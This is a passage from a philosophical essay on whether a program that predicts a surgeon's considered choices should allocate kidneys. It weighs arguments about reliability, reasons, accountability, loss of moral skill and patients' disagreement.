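DeVita also asks whose judgements a program should learn from. If it predicts one surgeon's choice for his own use, it should clearly learn from his, because he wants to know what he himself would decide. A patient might still ask why his views should determine who gets the kidney, but they also determine it when he decides at 3 a.m. without a program, and she has no say in which surgeon is on call.

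A program at least lets the hospital ask more people. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest "collective reflective equilibrium", in which a program learns people's values from research on their judgements and behaviour. These values are weighed against ethical principles, and either may have to be revised. But someone would still have to decide whose values to study, so this only partly answers DeVita's question.

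His remaining worry is that even with a complete list of relevant features, people will legitimately disagree about how to weigh them, such as whether overall health should count for more than age, or whether time on the waiting list matters most. To predict the surgeon's decisions, a program needs only the weights the surgeon uses, and it can infer those from his choices. Whether those weights are correct is a separate question, which would also arise if the surgeon chose without the program.

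Demaree-Cotton and colleagues point out that stating the weights can also help people argue about them. If a program's recommendation gives a certain weight to the patient's welfare, an ethics committee can argue that welfare should count for more in this case. The committee may then understand its own reasoning better, even if it rejects the recommendation.

A program also doesn't have to present its weights as right. In the earlier example, patient A would gain ten more years of life than patient B, but B has waited three years longer. On those two features alone, B should get the kidney only if a year of waiting counts for more than 3.3 years of life. The program could report that figure and let the surgeon judge whether waiting counts for that much. Colleagues who equate a year of waiting with one, two or three years of life would all choose A, so they wouldn't need to settle their disagreement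 in this case. If the figure were 2, they would need to, and DeVita would be right that no calculation can settle it for them.

DeVita adds that people don't always choose according to a rule or their own past behaviour, which makes their judgements hard to predict from data. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a reliable predictor, but it matters much less once we assume that one exists. A reliable predictor allows for the surgeon departing from his usual pattern when he would do so for a good reason, and a departure he would make only because he was tired isn't part of his considered judgement.

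### Deciding for the right reasons

In the fourth statement, reliability is the only issue. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, a 2024 article about AI judges, Afrouzi argues that something would be missing even if their rulings were identical to those of good human judges.

Afrouzi imagines a Martian who can track every particle in the universe, and can therefore predict word for word what a human judge would write. A second creature, the syntax monster, predicts rulings equally well from patterns in earlier texts. Suppose these creatures replace human judges, and one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. The Martian can say only that, given how the particles were arranged, the court's printer would have produced this order if a human had been judging. The monster can say only which patterns of words tend to go together. Neither is a justification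 for the order, so Tom could reasonably laugh and leave. Afrouzi thinks AI judges are in the same position, because they too reach their rulings through correlations.

He doesn't extend this to every job. A court's decision needs to rest on a justification, but a literary critic's review doesn't, so he sees no comparable defect in a newspaper printing the monster's prediction of what its critic would write.

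Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar, holds that an AI judge need only write persuasive arguments for its rulings. Afrouzi replies that the AI wouldn't have based its decisions on those arguments. He adds that many legal cases have no right outcome until a court settles them, so an outcome is right partly because the court reached it by considering reasons.

Suppose patient B asks why she didn't get the kidney. Telling her that the surgeon would have chosen patient A doesn't give her a reason for choosing A. The surgeon would have had a reason, such as A's ten extra years of life, and a good enough program could predict that reason too. Afrouzi would say that the program's choice still wasn't based on those ten years.

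The hospital can partly test whether the program's explanation is true by giving it the same two patients with equal life expectancies. If the program still picks A, the explanation was false. If it switches to B, the choice at least depended on the fact in the explanation. That wouldn't satisfy Afrouzi, who thinks correlations can never supply the right kind of basis. But we could hardly test the surgeon's explanation any better, since people often make up their reasons afterwards.

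Afrouzi replies to this comparison that if human reasons were also a sham, that would discredit human judges without justifying the use of machines. This is fair, but if we can't show that either of them acts on the reasons it gives, their reasons don't justify preferring one to the other, and we are back to comparing reliability. He concedes that juries are a serious difficulty for his argument because they give no reasons at all, and he may have to limit it to trials without them.

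The argument is also weaker in a hospital than in a court. A ruling may be right partly because of how the court reached it, but whether a patient survives doesn't depend on anyone's reasons for treating her. When critics point to overloaded courts, Afrouzi answers that governments could fund them properly, so nobody has to choose between AI judges and long delays. More funding could also have put more doctors on duty before the pileup, but it can't help a casualty who will bleed to death in the next ten minutes.

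He says the hard question is how much accuracy we are willing to give up for reasons. If the surgeon alone would be right on 70 nights out of 100 and the program on 80, insisting on the surgeon means ten more wrong choices in every hundred. Someone might gladly accept that many extra errors to have a human judge settle a quarrel over ten shillings, but refuse to accept them in a decision about a kidney.

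People may also want an explanation. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues say good decision-making in clinical ethics has two goals, getting the decision right and explaining it, and they think a program can't itself take part in the human process of justifying a decision to a patient. Under a deadline, though, the explanation usually comes later. The surgeon can speak to patient B in the morning whether he or the program made the choice. If the program made it, and he has gone through the charts by then and agrees, he can give her reasons he accepts, but he can't tell her that anyone weighed them that night.

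Finally, somebody should have to answer for the choice. The bioethicist Craig Klugman says in *Artificial intelligence soon could transform the field of clinical ethics* that an AI "will never have to face the emotional and existential consequences" of a decision that may end a life. A hospital can name a person to answer for what its program does, but someone who cannot change the program or switch it off only takes the blame.

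### A perfect predictor as adviser

We can suppose that the surgeon's program always correctly predicts what he would choose on reflection if he didn't hear its prediction. The condition that he doesn't hear it is needed because no program could correctly tell a surgeon what he will choose if he always does the opposite of what it says.

If the program perfectly predicts what the surgeon would choose, several objections no longer apply. Hard cases and distorted training answers don't lead to wrong predictions. The program must also have any news that the surgeon's colleagues could have given him, such as a candidate's fever, because he would have taken it into account. Huck Finn's problem remains, because if the surgeon's settled principles are bad, the program will perfectly predict bad choices.

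At first the program only advises him, which is the use Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have in mind. He chooses B and the program recommends A. He now knows that he would choose A on reflection, so if he trusts his reflection he has no reason to stick with B, even if he can't see what is wrong with it. He can refuse the advice but will hardly ever have grounds to, so it works much like an automated decision. The difference is that he can ask for the reasons, accept them as his own and answer for the result. Afrouzi's objection doesn't apply if he has time to do this, but it does if he merely taps "accept".

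The worry about lost moral skill also begins here. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) distinguishes two ways of learning from someone. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she takes his word for it, or he can point to the window so that she sees for herself. A moral adviser that only gives verdicts is like Rahij telling her. Its users may do the right thing without understanding why, and if they lose access to it, they are no better at judging than before. They may even be worse from lack of practice, as people who always use satellite navigation can lose their sense of direction.

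Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, likewise say that AI can either supplement a person's own reasoning or supplant it, and they call the danger of supplanting it "cognitive surrender". But a machine can also teach. Landes and colleagues mention professional Go players who improved after observing how programs play. They would like a moral adviser to question its users, as Socrates did, and let them find the answer. The surgeon has no time for that at 3 a.m. but could do it in the afternoon with last year's cases.

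The doctor would have good reason to worry about losing his skill, because the program predicts his considered choices. If ten years of following its advice left him with a poorer grasp of what matters, even a perfect program would predict poorer choices. The hospital could keep using the predictions from his best years, but they would reflect judgment he no longer has and wouldn't take the newest treatments into account. However, he may not lose much skill by making fewer choices at 3 a.m., since he rarely found out whether they were right. He needs to practise reflection, which he can do when he is rested.

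### The predictor alone, and a patient who disagrees

Suppose the hospital next lets the surgeon sleep and the program decide. The program picks A, and the staff prepare her for the operation. He would have chosen the same patient had he followed its advice, so anyone who cares only about results has no new reason to object. But nobody considered the patients' claims that night, so Afrouzi's objection now applies fully. The worry about skill also grows, because the surgeon no longer has a chance to disagree with the program.

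The surgeon could answer that he decided earlier, for reasons he can state, that the program should act for him when he has no time to reflect. Afrouzi accepts something like this for traffic lights because, in his view, the demand to stop at a red light comes from the law and not from the light. But if that excuse covered every machine, a parliament could defeat his argument by passing a law that required everyone to obey an AI judge. The two cases presumably differ because people can explain why a red light should mean stop, whereas a general order to obey a program gives no reasons for any of its rulings. The surgeon's position is somewhere in between. He can defend his decision to rely on the program, but he can review each choice only the next day, after A has received the kidney.

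Now suppose that patient B, who is 68, rejects the surgeon's values. She thinks that counting years of life treats old people as worth less, and that the kidney should go to whoever has waited longest. The program's perfect record doesn't answer her objection, because she accepts that the surgeon would make the predicted choice on reflection but thinks it would be wrong. DeVita's first two replies support her. The surgeon's considered judgement isn't right merely because he would stand by it, and it isn't obvious why his should decide.

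However, the patient would have the same complaint if the surgeon had got up, read every chart and chosen A himself. Her own judgement can't settle the matter either, because she wants the kidney. She can reasonably ask the hospital to listen to people who share her view, then adopt and publish a rule, and let her challenge how staff applied it. A program that follows a published rule may serve her better here than a surgeon whose preferences nobody has written down, but a program that copies his preferences without publishing them does not.

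Things are different when the decision concerns only the patient. Suppose a kidney of doubtful quality becomes available and no other patient can use it. On reflection, the surgeon would turn it down and wait for a better one, but she would rather take the risk than spend another year on dialysis. Acting on a perfect prediction of his choice would then override her, just as he would if he decided without asking her. If she is awake, the staff should ask her. If she can't answer, they need a prediction of what she would choose, and the surgeon's considered judgement can't replace it.
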